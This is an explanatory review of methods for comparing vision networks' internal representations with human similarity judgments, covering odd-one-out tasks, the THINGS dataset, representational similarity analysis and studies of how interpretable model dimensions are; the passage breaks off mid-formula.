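# Comparing machine representations with human similarity judgments, and the risk of groupings that people cannot perceive

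## What similarity judgments are and how a model is compared with them

A similarity judgment is a person's answer to a question about how alike things are. In the widely used odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models (neural networks that learn from large collections of images) pick the cat because they rely more on surface features such as background colour and texture.

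Researchers use people's similarity judgments as a reference because people often agree with one another, and because users can more easily predict and correct a model that sorts things the way they do. People's answers may be a poor reference for a model that detects real differences people cannot see, since people may be wrong where the two disagree.

Lampinen and Greff count the cat as the wrong answer. Most people give a different answer, but nothing in the photographs makes the cat wrong. Agreement with most people is a good enough standard for software that sorts holiday pictures. It is less reliable for a model that outperforms people at some task, and one worry about such models is that they will group things in ways that people can neither recognise nor check.

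### Representations

A vision model converts a photograph into a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, which is the model's representation of the photograph. These numbers can be read as coordinates, so each photograph is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A photograph of a sheep lies close to one of another sheep and far from one of a cake. A grouping is a set of inputs whose points lie near one another, meaning that the model treats them as alike.

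Researchers often measure how near two lists are by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The lists (2, 1) and (1, 3) give 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, and a higher total means the lists are more alike. Another common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which ignores the overall size of the numbers.

Neuroscientists describe brains in the same terms. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) treats each neuron in a brain region as one dimension of a space, and each object a person sees as a point in that space. It defines the representation by the arrangement of all the points. The next stage of processing can easily group items whose points are close together.

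Researchers cannot directly read a tidy list like this from a person looking at a sheep, so they mostly have to infer how people represent things from what people say and do.

### From judgments to a map

Multidimensional scaling is the classic tool for working backwards from a table of judged similarities to an arrangement of points, with similar items close together and dissimilar items far apart. For example, it can rebuild a map of twelve cities from the distances between them, though the map might come out upside down or mirror-reversed. Psychologists had been working on the problem since 1938, and the 1968 article *The psychophysical dimensions of similarity among random shapes* credits the then-recent breakthroughs to Shepard in 1962 and Kruskal in 1964.

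In outline, a researcher collects a judgment for every pair of items and ranks the pairs from most to least alike. A program places the items as points on a plane (or in more dimensions), measures the distances between them, and checks how far the order of the distances departs from the order of the judgments. It shifts the points a little to reduce the mismatch and repeats until no further shift helps. The program uses only the order of the judgments, so the researcher doesn't have to assume that a rating of 8 means exactly twice as alike as a 4. Order alone still constrains the points tightly when there are enough pairs. Twelve items make 66 pairs, and a full ranking of them leaves twelve points on a plane very little room to move. The researcher chooses the number of dimensions and decides afterwards what they stand for, and both steps involve some guesswork.

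A human map of this sort and a model's cloud of points have no axes in common, and one may have three dimensions while the other has a thousand. Shepard and Chipman found a way around this in 1970. They argued that an internal representation need not resemble its object, so your representation of a square need not be square. Instead, the relations among representations should match the relations among objects. If a square is more like a rectangle than like a star, then the internal response to the square should be more like the response to the rectangle than like the response to the star. This is called second-order isomorphism. *Renewing the respect for similarity* gives a further reason to drop first-order isomorphism, where the representation resembles the object, because a picture in the head would still have to be interpreted.

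Representational alignment is the degree to which any two systems arrange the same items in the same pattern of similarities. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys its use in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, where it goes by at least half a dozen names.

Models can do very well on such comparisons. In *Evidence for Shepard's Law in the Representational Spaces of Deep Vision Models*, Carstensen, Frankland and Favila (2025) used people's ratings, from 0 to 10, of image pairs from six sets of 120 images (animals, fruits, furniture and so on). They built human maps from these ratings by scaling and compared the distances in the maps with the distances inside 26 vision models. The models' distances explained about 87% of the variation in the human distances, while distances computed directly from pixels explained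 8%. Averaging may account for some of this close fit, since they sorted the image pairs into 100 bins and took the mean of each, which smooths out disagreements over single pairs.

### Tversky's objections and Nosofsky's reply

All of this assumes that dissimilarity behaves like a distance. Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977), the classic attack on that assumption, examined the rules that any distance must obey. One of them is symmetry, which means that the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a. Tversky chose 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other and asked 69 Israeli students which order they preferred for each comparison. For one pair, 66 of them preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 preferred the reverse. Two further groups of 77 then rated the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with each group seeing the countries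 in the opposite order. On average, people gave higher ratings when the less prominent country came first.

The asymmetry also appears when people don't have to interpret a sentence. Tversky describes an experiment in which 32 people saw two block letters in quick succession and had only to press a key for "same" or "different". They wrongly pressed "same" 17.1% of the time when the letter under test formed part of the standard letter (for example, an F against an E), and 12.4% of the time when the standard letter formed part of the letter under test.

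Tversky's own theory replaced points with sets of features. If A and B are the features of objects a and b, then

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

where f measures how much a set of features stands out. Shared features raise the similarity, and features that only one object has lower it. If people attend more to the subject of the comparison than to the thing they compare it with, α is larger than β, and the subject's own peculiarities cost more. North Korea, as the less prominent country, had fewer of them to lose by.

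Another rule is that the distance from a to c can never be greater than the distance from a to b plus the distance from b to c. Tversky's example against this is that Jamaica is like Cuba (they are neighbours) and Cuba is like Russia (they were political allies), yet Jamaica is nothing like Russia. He admitted that such examples don't strictly refute the rule, but they do suggest that people compare different pairs on different grounds.

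The other items shown can also change a similarity judgment. Tversky asked students which of three countries was most like Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% said Sweden and 36% said Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% said Sweden and 60% said Hungary. Tversky proposed that the third country changes how people group the whole set, and that people then give more weight to the features that define those groups.

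A simpler explanation is that Norway takes votes from Sweden. Sweden's 14% and Norway's 26% give a Nordic share of 40%, down from 49%, so the combined share fell by only 9 points, compared with 35 for Sweden alone. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated the experiments with larger samples and a preregistered plan. They found Tversky's pattern again, with an average effect of 4.75%. When they then had people rank all the options, so that votes could no longer split, the pooled data showed no sign of a remaining effect.

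So Tversky's most famous demonstration of context looks weak, but other evidence supports his conclusion. *Similarity in context* (Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt, 1997) found reliable circles in people's judgments, in which a target is more like A than B, more like B than C, and more like C than A. No fixed set of similarities can reproduce this pattern.

Nosofsky's reply, in 1986, was to keep the geometry and let it stretch. In a simple form, the distance between items x and y is

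$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k (x_k - y_k)^2}$$

where each dimension k has a weight w that depends on the context. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, have a set of pictures that suits this well: a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Score each on two dimensions, "animal" and "vehicle", so that the dog is (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1) and the cart (1, 1). With equal weights the cart is exactly as far from the dog as from the canoe. Now add a picture of a deer as context, and suppose that this raises the weight on "animal" to 4. The cart is then at distance 2 from the canoe and still at distance 1 from the dog, and the canoe becomes the odd one out. With the deer in view, that is what people chose.

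Born and colleagues trained a small network to set the stretching based on the context image, and it predicted people's choices up to 15% better than a version with fixed similarities. The way they built the data contributed to this improvement, because the context image was already part of the question the original participants answered. Those participants had picked, out of eight images, the two most like a central one, and had never compared the three images of a triplet with each other.

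Stretching cannot account for asymmetry, because the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a whatever the weights. Most studies of vision models keep symmetric distances and use questions in which no item serves as the standard.

### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask people to rate how alike two items are, from 1 to 9. Each person gives a graded answer for every pair, which is more information than most other methods provide. But n items make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of ratings grows quickly. *Similarity ratings for basic-level categories from the Nosofsky et al. (2018) database* puts the time for rating the 66 pairs among 12 items at five to ten minutes. The 1,854 photographs in THINGS, a large public collection of human odd-one-out judgments, make 1.7 million pairs, which would take more than two thousand hours to rate even at the faster speed. People get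 tired and their standards drift long before then. They also use scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5.

Arranging items on a screen is much faster. In the task behind *The Pictures by Category and Similarity (PiCS) database*, a person drags 36 objects into an open area and puts similar ones close together, which gives the distances between all 630 pairs at once. But items can differ in many ways, and *Audio-Tokens* points out that a two-dimensional layout makes people ignore some of these differences. People must also compare each new item with everything already placed. Having them arrange several overlapping subsets and combining the results eases the problem but takes more time.

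In a two-choice comparison, people see a reference item and two candidates and choose the candidate that is more like the reference. This takes little effort, but the answer doesn't show how much closer the chosen candidate is or how similar the two candidates are to each other. Random guessing will be right about half the time. Adding a third candidate can bring back the vote-splitting that Evers and Lakens found.

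The odd-one-out task has no reference item. Someone who picks c as the odd one out of a, b and c has in effect judged a and b more alike than a and c, and more alike than b and c, so one answer settles two comparisons. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, note that differences in how people use rating scales hardly affect the task. However, a single answer doesn't show how much more alike the two remaining items are. Researchers can only get graded values by pooling many answers, usually from many people, so differences between individuals tend to get lost. The number of possible triplets can also be very large. The THINGS photographs make about 1.06 billion, and 4.7 million answers can cover less than half a percent of them.

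The wording of the question may also affect people's judgments. Tversky found that 67% of one group judged West and East Germany more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal, while 70% of another group judged the Germanies more different from each other than Ceylon and Nepal. People seem to look for shared features when asked about similarity and for distinguishing features when asked about difference. Analysts of odd-one-out data treat "which one is least like the others?" and "which two are most alike?" as the same question, but people might not always do so.

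None of these methods cleanly separates what people see from what they know. Participants in the PiCS task were told to judge by looks alone and ignore what each object was or did, but its creators concede that some may not have managed this. Zettersten, Suffill and Lupyan showed in *Nameability affects subjective and objective measures of visual similarity* that the words people associate with shapes predict how similar they judge those shapes to be. Someone who rejects the starfish may be relying on knowledge of biology as much as on what they see. A model that fails to match such answers might be missing something visible in the picture, or knowledge that the picture doesn't contain.

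### Scoring a model against people

Representational similarity analysis turns Shepard and Chipman's idea into a routine. As Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe it, the steps are these:

1. Present the same items to both systems and record the response to each item. For a model the response is its list of numbers, for a brain region a pattern of activity. Human similarity ratings can go straight into step 2.
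2. Within each system, compute how dissimilar the responses to each pair of items are. A common measure is 1 minus the correlation between the two lists. Put the results in a table with one row and one column per item.
3. Correlate the two tables, entry by entry. Many researchers use only the rank order of the entries, in case the two scales don't match.

*Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* uses 118 images, so it has a 118 by 118 table for each layer of the network, each brain region and each millisecond of the recordings. Researchers can compare any of these tables directly, without working out which neuron corresponds to which unit in the network. To test whether a correlation between two tables could be due to chance, they shuffle the item labels many times and count how often the shuffled labels give a correlation at least as high.

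Odd-one-out answers call for a different calculation, because the human data are choices. The rule for the model is to find the most similar pair among the three images and reject the remaining one. To get probabilities, Avitan and Golan, like others before them, use a formula known as a softmax. With S for the similarity of a pair,

$$p(a \text{ is the odd one out}) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

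The more alike b and c are, the more likely the model is to reject a. If S_ab = 2, S_ac = 1, S_bc = 0 and T = 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The model then rejects c with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.665, b with probability 0.245 and a with probability 0.090.

The temperature, T, controls how strongly the model favours its most probable choice. At T = 2 the probability of picking c drops to 0.51, and at T = 0.5 it rises to 0.87. Because c is the most probable choice in each case, temperature does not affect a score that only counts whether the model's most probable choice matches the person's.

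Interpreting such a score requires two reference points. The lower one is 33.3%, the score expected from guessing. The upper one is the noise ceiling, an estimate of how well any model could predict individual answers, based on how often people agree with one another. People disagree on some triplets, so no model could match every answer. In Lampinen and Greff's examples, everyone rejects the cake when the other pictures are a tapir and a sheep, but people split over lemons, a red telephone box and a gazelle. For the THINGS ceiling, 30 people judged the same 1,000 triplets. Avitan and Golan compared each person's answer with the majority vote of the other 29, and the two matched 67.8% of the time on average. A model that scores 50% is therefore about halfway from guessing to the ceiling, (50 − 33.3)/(67.8 − 33.3) ≈ 0.48.

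The ceiling is an average over triplets on which people agree to very different degrees. It would also be about 67% if people agreed completely on half the triplets and guessed on the other half. The overall score would then not show whether a model lost points on triplets with a clear human answer or on triplets without one.

A model's score also depends on whether researchers adjusted its representation first. Zero-shot alignment is agreement with people using the representation as it stands. For fitted alignment, researchers first adjust the representation to predict human answers, usually with a linear transformation, which multiplies each list of numbers by a grid of weights. The transformation can stretch dimensions, as Nosofsky's weights do, and also mix them, but it stays the same for every question. For a list of 1,000 numbers, the full grid has a million weights to fit.

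A high fitted score shows that something close to the human arrangement can be recovered from the model, but not that the model arranges things that way on its own. The wrong model can even score highest. Avitan and Golan generated artificial "human" answers from one of twenty fitted models at a time, then refitted all twenty to those answers. Even with millions of answers, the model that had generated them scored highest less than 80% of the time.

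### Three things "aligned" can mean

When researchers call a model "aligned with human perception", they may mean that it finds the same things similar as people do, that it makes the same choices and errors, or that it uses and ignores the same features. A model can match people in one of these ways but not in the others.

A model can name objects as people do and still represent the similarities between them differently. Lampinen and Greff mention models that identify hundreds of makes of car but fail to capture what a car has in common with an aeroplane. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite work in which better object recognition models often matched human similarity judgments less closely. Two systems can also fail on completely different pictures, even if each is right about 90% of the same set.

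Two systems with identical similarities can place the boundary between "cat" and "dog" differently, because a choice depends on both the representation and the rule the system applies to it. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that closer representations do not always bring closer behaviour.

Features are the hardest of the three to identify. Two systems can use the same features, say colour and shape, and disagree about similarity because one gives colour more weight. In that case the zero-shot score might be poor and the fitted score excellent. It is more worrying when two systems use different features and still agree. Suppose that in some collection every sheep stands on grass and every boat floats on water. A system that judges by the object and a system that judges by the background will produce nearly the same table of similarities and nearly the same odd-one-out choices, and representational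 similarity analysis will score them as a close match. Telling them apart requires a picture that breaks the pattern, such as a sheep on a beach. *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, by Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, is about the hazards of inferring shared features from such a match. Carstensen and colleagues found close agreement between networks and people, but acknowledge that the two differ substantially in how they recognise objects.

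## The THINGS judgments: the dimensions people and networks use to group objects

THINGS is a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, all concrete and easy to photograph. *THINGSplus*, a later extension, counts 26,107 pictures in all. Researchers at the US National Institute of Mental Health took one picture of each object and showed random triplets, without labels, to paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who picked the odd one out. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (Zheng, Baker and colleagues, 2019) used the first 1.45 million answers, after excluding the 8.65% of responses that came from workers who answered suspiciously fast, favoured one position or left blanks. By 2023 the total had reached 4.70 million answers from 12,340 people, which Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) released publicly in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection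 of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*. Other researchers have since scored many networks against these answers and trained new ones on them.

Even with 4.7 million answers, any two objects appeared together only about eight times on average, usually with a different third object, which is far too few to measure the similarity of each pair directly. The researchers therefore assumed that people rely on a limited number of properties, such as being food or being red. With 66 properties, there are about 122,000 numbers to estimate and more than 30 answers for each.

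### Learning the dimensions

Zheng and colleagues called their method Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers for each item, much like a network's representation, but this one comes from the human answers alone. The pictures themselves play no part in the calculation, which goes as follows:

1. Give each object 90 random numbers, none of them below zero.
2. For each triplet, multiply and add matching numbers to get the three similarities, and turn these into probabilities with the softmax formula, at a temperature of 1.
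3. Adjust the numbers to make people's actual answers more probable, with a small penalty on the size of every number.
4. After 1,000 passes through the data, discard the dimensions on which nearly every object has shrunk to zero.

In symbols, the program looks for the weights that minimise

$$-\sum_{\text{answers}} \log p(\text{answer}) + \lambda \sum_{i,k} x_{ik}, \qquad x_{ik} \geq 0$$

where x_ik is the weight of object i on dimension k, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Zheng and colleagues tried a range of values for λ and kept the one that best predicted the 10% of answers they had set aside. Of the 90 dimensions 49 survived, and the median object had a weight above zero on 14 of them.

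The penalty and the ban on negative numbers make the dimensions interpretable. Without them, rotating all the points together would leave every prediction unchanged, so the axes would have no particular meaning. Because no weight is negative, one dimension can't cancel another, and each weight shows how much of a property the object has, with zero meaning none.

The dimensions still depend partly on chance. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the calculation 11 times from other random starting points, they got between 47 and 50 dimensions. About 39 of these matched closely between any two runs, leaving roughly ten in each run without a close counterpart in the other.

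People name each dimension last, by looking at the pictures with the highest weights on it and writing down what those pictures seem to have in common. Riesenhuber (2020) reports in *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on that year's fuller account of the 49 dimensions, that participants labelled most of them easily and consistently. The later set of 66, listed in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), includes "food-related", "red" and "valuable or precious", but also "decay-related or grainy", "repetitive or spiky" and "oriented or many things". Labels like the last three look like attempts to cover pictures that no single word fits.

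### One triplet worked through

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a tomato could go with a lipstick because both are red, or with a rock because people can throw both. The weights below are invented for illustration, but the dimensions are four of the real ones. The last row is for a second triplet.

| | food-related | red | spherical or voluminous | feminine (stereotypical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
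| tomato | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| lipstick | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| rock | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| milk | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tomato and the lipstick overlap only on "red", so their similarity is 1.2 × 1.0 = 1.2. The tomato and the rock overlap only on shape, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the lipstick and the rock don't overlap. The softmax formula gives the rock a 59% chance of being the odd one out, the lipstick 24% and the tomato 18%. The tomato's largest weight, on "food-related", makes no difference because neither of the other objects is food.

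If milk replaces the rock, the tomato and the milk have a similarity of 1.8 × 1.0 = 1.8, and the lipstick becomes the most likely odd one out, at 58%. The similarity of tomato and lipstick is still 1.2, but the tomato and the milk are now more similar than that. Context affects the model's predictions only in this way. The model can't reproduce the circles that Goldstone and colleagues found, where the similarity people see between two objects itself changes with the comparison. It also doesn't separately represent the worker who thinks of throwing things and pairs the tomato with the rock, a choice it includes in the 24%.

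Real objects have more dimensions than this, but not many more matter for any one object. Riesenhuber notes that keeping only 6 to 11 of the 49 dimensions for each object preserved 95–99% of the embedding's performance.

### How well they predict people

Zheng and colleagues first tested the embedding on new triplets, each judged by at least 20 people. It predicted 63.7% of individual answers, against a noise ceiling of 67.3%, or about 89% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. The best text-derived embedding, which used no human similarity judgments, predicted 49.3%.

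A harder test used 48 objects from 48 different categories, and people judged every possible triplet of them. Zheng and colleagues refitted the embedding without any triplet that contained two or more of the 48, so its predictions of their similarities relied on how each compared with other objects. It correctly predicted 59.2% of the answers, and the predicted similarities of pairs correlated with the measured ones at 0.90. Accuracy on single answers fell partly because the triplets contained few obvious pairs. Averaging over many triplets removes much of the noise in single answers.

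The human answers gave less of an advantage on other tasks. The embedding assigned 84.6% of objects to the correct category out of 23, and so did one of the text-derived lists. Another text-derived list was very slightly better at predicting how typical an object is of its category.

Riesenhuber also describes a test in which participants rated objects along each dimension after seeing only example pictures from its high and low ends. Their ratings predicted people's similarity judgments for pairs of those objects. So people can place objects on these dimensions by looking, which a recognisable grouping requires.

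The larger set of answers raised the count from 49 dimensions to 66, almost exactly what Hebart and colleagues had extrapolated from smaller samples. Some of the new dimensions came from splitting old ones, such as "plant-related" and "green", and others were narrower, such as dessert within food. Overall accuracy did not improve (64.6% before, 64.1% after), but predictions of similarity within a category, such as animals, improved on seven of eight older datasets. The number 66 has no special significance, and *Core dimensions of human material perception* found 36 dimensions using 1.8 million judgments of a similar kind about 200 materials.

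### Networks in the same task

The same procedure can be used on any system that can pick an odd one out. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) applied it to VGG-16, an older vision network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*. They recorded the network's representation, just before its output, of each of 24,102 pictures of the THINGS objects. For each of 20 million random triplets, they then applied the usual rule that the odd one out is the picture left over from the most similar pair. A newer version of the embedding method gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

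Two experts rated every dimension as semantic (about what the object is), visual (about how it looks), mixed or unclear. The human dimensions were mostly semantic, with only a few mixed ones. VGG-16 and four other networks had consistently larger shares of visual and mixed dimensions than people did, and the visual bias was even stronger in VGG-16's earlier layers. The experts could not interpret 6 of VGG-16's 70 dimensions (8.57%) and 5 of the 68 human ones (7.35%).

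A label can fit the top-scoring images of a dimension and still describe the dimension badly, so a fitting label does not guarantee that people can recognise how a network groups objects. When Mahner and colleagues generated new images to score as high as possible on a dimension, the images seemed to match its label. But a direct comparison showed that the network's dimensions only approximated the human ones and reflected the labelled property less consistently.

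In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) had two 2023 chatbots each judge the same 4.7 million triplets that people had judged. ChatGPT-3.5 received names and short descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision received the pictures. Du and colleagues chose to keep 66 dimensions for each model to match the human set, so the equal numbers are not a finding.

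Du and colleagues judged 60 of the 66 dimensions easy to interpret for ChatGPT-3.5, 57 for Gemini and 62 for people. No single label clearly explained the rest. Members of the research team supplied the labels, so these counts are less certain than they look. Both chatbots had a larger share of semantic dimensions than people did, whereas VGG-16 had a smaller share. Neither chatbot had dimensions matching the human ones for red, white or black, but both had separate dimensions for vegetables, headwear and livestock, which people mostly fold into broader groups. Du and colleagues point out that people can obviously perceive a vegetable but don't seem to need the distinction when comparing objects this varied.

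A model can also give human-looking answers about similarity while some of its internal layers arrange the pictures quite differently. For Qwen2-VL, an open model that accepts pictures, Du and colleagues compared the similarities implied by its answers with those computed from its internal image features. The two correlated at only 0.38, and the answers matched human judgments much better than the features did (0.70 against 0.42). The features came from the image-processing part of the model, which comes before the language part, and this may explain much of the gap.

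### Dimensions that recur across models

Comparing only a few networks can't show whether an odd dimension is specific to one model or common among vision models. Mahner, Lam and colleagues compared 162 vision models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026). For each model, they computed the similarities among 22,248 THINGS pictures and broke the resulting table into 50 non-negative dimensions. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) applies a closely related method to the human THINGS judgments and recovers dimensions that match those found earlier.

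The researchers scored each of the 8,100 resulting dimensions for universality by pairing it with a counterpart in every other model and averaging how well each pair matched. A score of 0 meant no better than chance and 1 meant a perfect match. The highest score was 0.54. Online workers then looked at the top 64 pictures for each of 1,059 representative dimensions and decided whether the pictures shared a meaning, an appearance, both or neither.

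Of the least universal dimensions, 78% fell under "neither", compared with only 4% of the most universal ones. The more universal half of each model's dimensions also predicted human choices in the odd-one-out task better, with 42% correct against 37% for the other half. Both figures are low, at roughly a quarter and a tenth of the way from guessing to the ceiling of about 68%.

The 78% figure is the most worrying in this literature so far, particularly because removing a model-specific dimension damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarities about as much as removing a universal one. But the workers had no training and never had to pick out new members of a group, so their failure to find a common theme doesn't prove that a grouping is unrecognisable. The method may also cause some of the incoherence, since Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that non-negative dimensions can't recover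 features that a network stores on top of one another.

Across 101 models, universality had essentially no correlation with accuracy at recognising objects (−0.04), and across all 162 it was unrelated to model size. These results give no evidence that models group objects in more idiosyncratic ways as they improve.

### Whose judgments they are

The human judgments in all these comparisons are averaged over online workers. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* reports 12,340 workers, including 6,619 women and 4,400 men, with a mean age of 36.7 among those who gave their age. They earned ten cents for every 20 triplets. Du and colleagues say the sample is probably biased towards English speakers who are comfortable with technology, though they expect relative similarity judgments to vary less between populations than other measures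 would.

Pooling the judgments hides how much these people differ. Hebart and colleagues showed some workers the same triplet twice, and they repeated their own answer about 86% of the time, compared with a ceiling of about 68% between people. The repeat came after only 16 to 20 other triplets, so some workers may have remembered their first answer, and the true figure is probably lower. Even so, much of what looks like noise in the pooled data could be stable differences between individuals, and the embedding treats both as chance. A model that copied one worker perfectly would fall short of the 68% ceiling unless that worker always chose the majority answer.

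Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments*, tried to model the differences between people. Eight people each arranged the same 100 photographs of scenes by similarity. The researchers took DreamSim, an existing model of average human judgments, and learned a separate set of weights for each person on the 1,792 numbers it uses to represent an image. These weights stretch the dimensions as Nosofsky's do, but they depend on the person instead of the context. The researchers then used the general and personal versions of DreamSim to adjust models that predict each participant's brain activity from a picture.

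Adjusting these models towards the average brought them closer to people's judgments but did not reproduce which participants judged alike. The personal versions did, and they matched the judgments best overall. The study had only eight participants, who arranged scenes instead of judging triplets of objects. But the result fits the gap that Hebart and colleagues found, and it suggests that a modest number of answers from one person can recover some of what averaging removes.

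The influence of culture is a bigger unknown. The objects all have names in American English, and dimensions such as "valuable or precious" and "feminine (stereotypical)" surely depend on where the workers grew up. Riesenhuber noted in 2020 that a task without words should suit people from many populations with different concepts. The THINGS judgments don't compare populations, so it would be rash to assume that the 66 dimensions hold for people in general.

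### Beyond everyday objects

The judgments used a single picture of each object, so they don't show whether people would tell apart two photographs of the same kind of thing. In the 2026 comparison, about 71% of the variation in the least universal, or most model-specific, dimensions lay between pictures of the same object, such as differences in viewpoint, texture or colour. For the most universal dimensions, 78% lay between different objects. The use of single pictures therefore partly explains why the model-specific dimensions did poorly at predicting human choices.

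The selection of objects has a similar effect. Every item is in THINGS because people already have a word for it, and ordinary workers can recognise nearly all of them. In medical scans, by contrast, the interesting differences lie within one kind of image and take years of training to see. Mahner and colleagues call studying visual content with little human relevance an important next step.

Most of these triplets also have no right answer. A network scores lower if it separates two mushrooms that people find nearly identical, even if only one of them is poisonous.

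## The 2023 comparison of vision networks with human choices, and later tests of the method

Researchers compared networks with human similarity judgments before the THINGS answers existed. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, paid more than 1,200 people to rate the similarity of pairs of photographs. Each pair came from one of six sets of 120 photographs: animals, cars, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. They compared the ratings with several networks, most of which had learned to name the objects in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In VGG, the network that did best, the similarities between representations explained 58% of the variation in people's ratings for animals, but only 19% for furniture.

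They then gave each position in the network's list its own weight, so that the similarity of photographs x and y became

$$S(x,y) = \sum_k w_k x_k y_k$$

Here x_k and y_k are the entries at position k in the two photographs' lists, and w_k is the weight for that position. With weights chosen to match the ratings, the figures rose to 84% for animals and 67% for furniture.

Much of this gain came from an easy test. Peterson and colleagues held out pairs of photographs, so a photograph in a test pair could also appear in training, paired with other photographs. When they held out individual photographs instead, the figures were 74% for animals and 35% for furniture. Averaged over the six sets, the gain from reweighting fell from 31 percentage points to 12.

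The weights also transferred badly. Those fitted to fruits explained 14% of the variation for animals, far less than the original representation did. Fitting the same weights to all six sets together worked better, raising the variation explained from 30% to 60%. Peterson and colleagues also report 53% to 63% for sets they left out of the fitting, but the figure for fruits (63%) is higher than when the weights were fitted to fruits themselves (53%), so these numbers are hard to interpret.

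Their second experiment gives more direct evidence on whether people can recognise a network's groupings. A program sorted new photographs into two, three or four clusters, using either the original or the reweighted similarities, and people learned by trial and error which key to press for each cluster. They were more accurate with the reweighted clusters but improved with practice on both. So people can learn at least some of the original network's groupings, though the ones tested were coarse groupings of familiar things.

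### Size, architecture, objective and data

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, extended the comparison to more than 75 networks. Many of the networks learned to name ImageNet categories. Others learned from unlabelled photographs or, like OpenAI's CLIP, by matching pictures to their captions. The largest vision transformer learned from JFT-3B, a private Google collection of about three billion labelled images.

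The 2023 comparison used three sets of human judgments. The main one was an earlier release of the THINGS answers, with 1.46 million responses and a noise ceiling of 67.2%. The other two each came from 20 people who arranged photographs on a screen by similarity, with 118 photographs in one set and 144 in the other.

Zero-shot scores on THINGS varied widely. One vision transformer trained on ImageNet matched 37.0% of people's choices, barely better than guessing, while the JFT-3B network matched 53.9%, about 61% of the way from guessing to the ceiling. Accuracy at naming ImageNet objects hardly predicted these scores (correlation 0.10). The odd-one-out format doesn't explain the weak correlation, because the correlation rose to 0.70 when Muttenthaler and colleagues built triplets with a correct answer, using two pictures from one broad category and one from another.

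To find out what does matter, they compared networks that differed in as little as possible. These are some of the pairs:

| What differs | Network | ImageNet accuracy | Zero-shot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Inception-V1 | 73.6% | 50.4% |
| | NASNet-Large | 80.8% | 51.7% |
| Objective | ResNet-50 with label smoothing | 77.6% | 45.8% |
| | ResNet-50 with cosine softmax | 77.9% | 52.8% |
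| Training data | ViT-B/32 on ImageNet | 72.1% | 37.5% |
| | ViT-B/32 on a larger ImageNet | 79.2% | 44.7% |

The architecture is how the network's parts are connected, and the objective is the quantity the network is trained to improve. Label smoothing trains a network to leave a little probability on every wrong category, while cosine softmax scores categories by the direction of the network's list of numbers for an image and ignores its length. The two versions of ResNet-50 name objects almost equally well, but they differ by 7 percentage points in how often they agree with people.

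The objective also mattered for networks trained without labels. SimCLR, which learns to place altered copies of a photograph close together and different photographs far apart, scored 47.3%. SwAV, which doesn't push individual photographs apart in this way, scored 42.3%, although it performed better on ImageNet. The number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a network) had no visible relationship with the score. The two smaller datasets showed the same pattern.

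Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the triplets by how much people were likely to disagree, to see whether the networks failed on clear questions or only on ambiguous ones. Most of the networks trained on ImageNet alone got 10% to 30% of the triplets wrong even where people were nearly unanimous. CLIP, similar image-and-text networks and the JFT-3B network made almost no errors on these triplets. Ambiguous questions therefore don't explain all of the ImageNet networks' disagreement with people, but they do explain most of the JFT-3B network's remaining errors.

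### The linear transformation

Peterson and colleagues could only scale each number up or down. Muttenthaler and colleagues used a full grid of weights, W, which can also mix the numbers. An invented example shows how W can change an answer. Each picture has two numbers, one for a sandy background and one for being a furry mammal: fox (2, 1), starfish (2, 0), cat (0, 1). The similarity is 4 for fox and starfish, 1 for fox and cat, and 0 for starfish and cat, so the network picks the cat as the odd one out. If W halves the first number and doubles the second, the lists become (1, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The fox and the cat now have the highest similarity, 4, so the network picks the starfish, as most people do.

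To find the best W, a program minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{answers}} \log p(\text{answer}) + \lambda \sum_{k,l} W_{kl}^2$$

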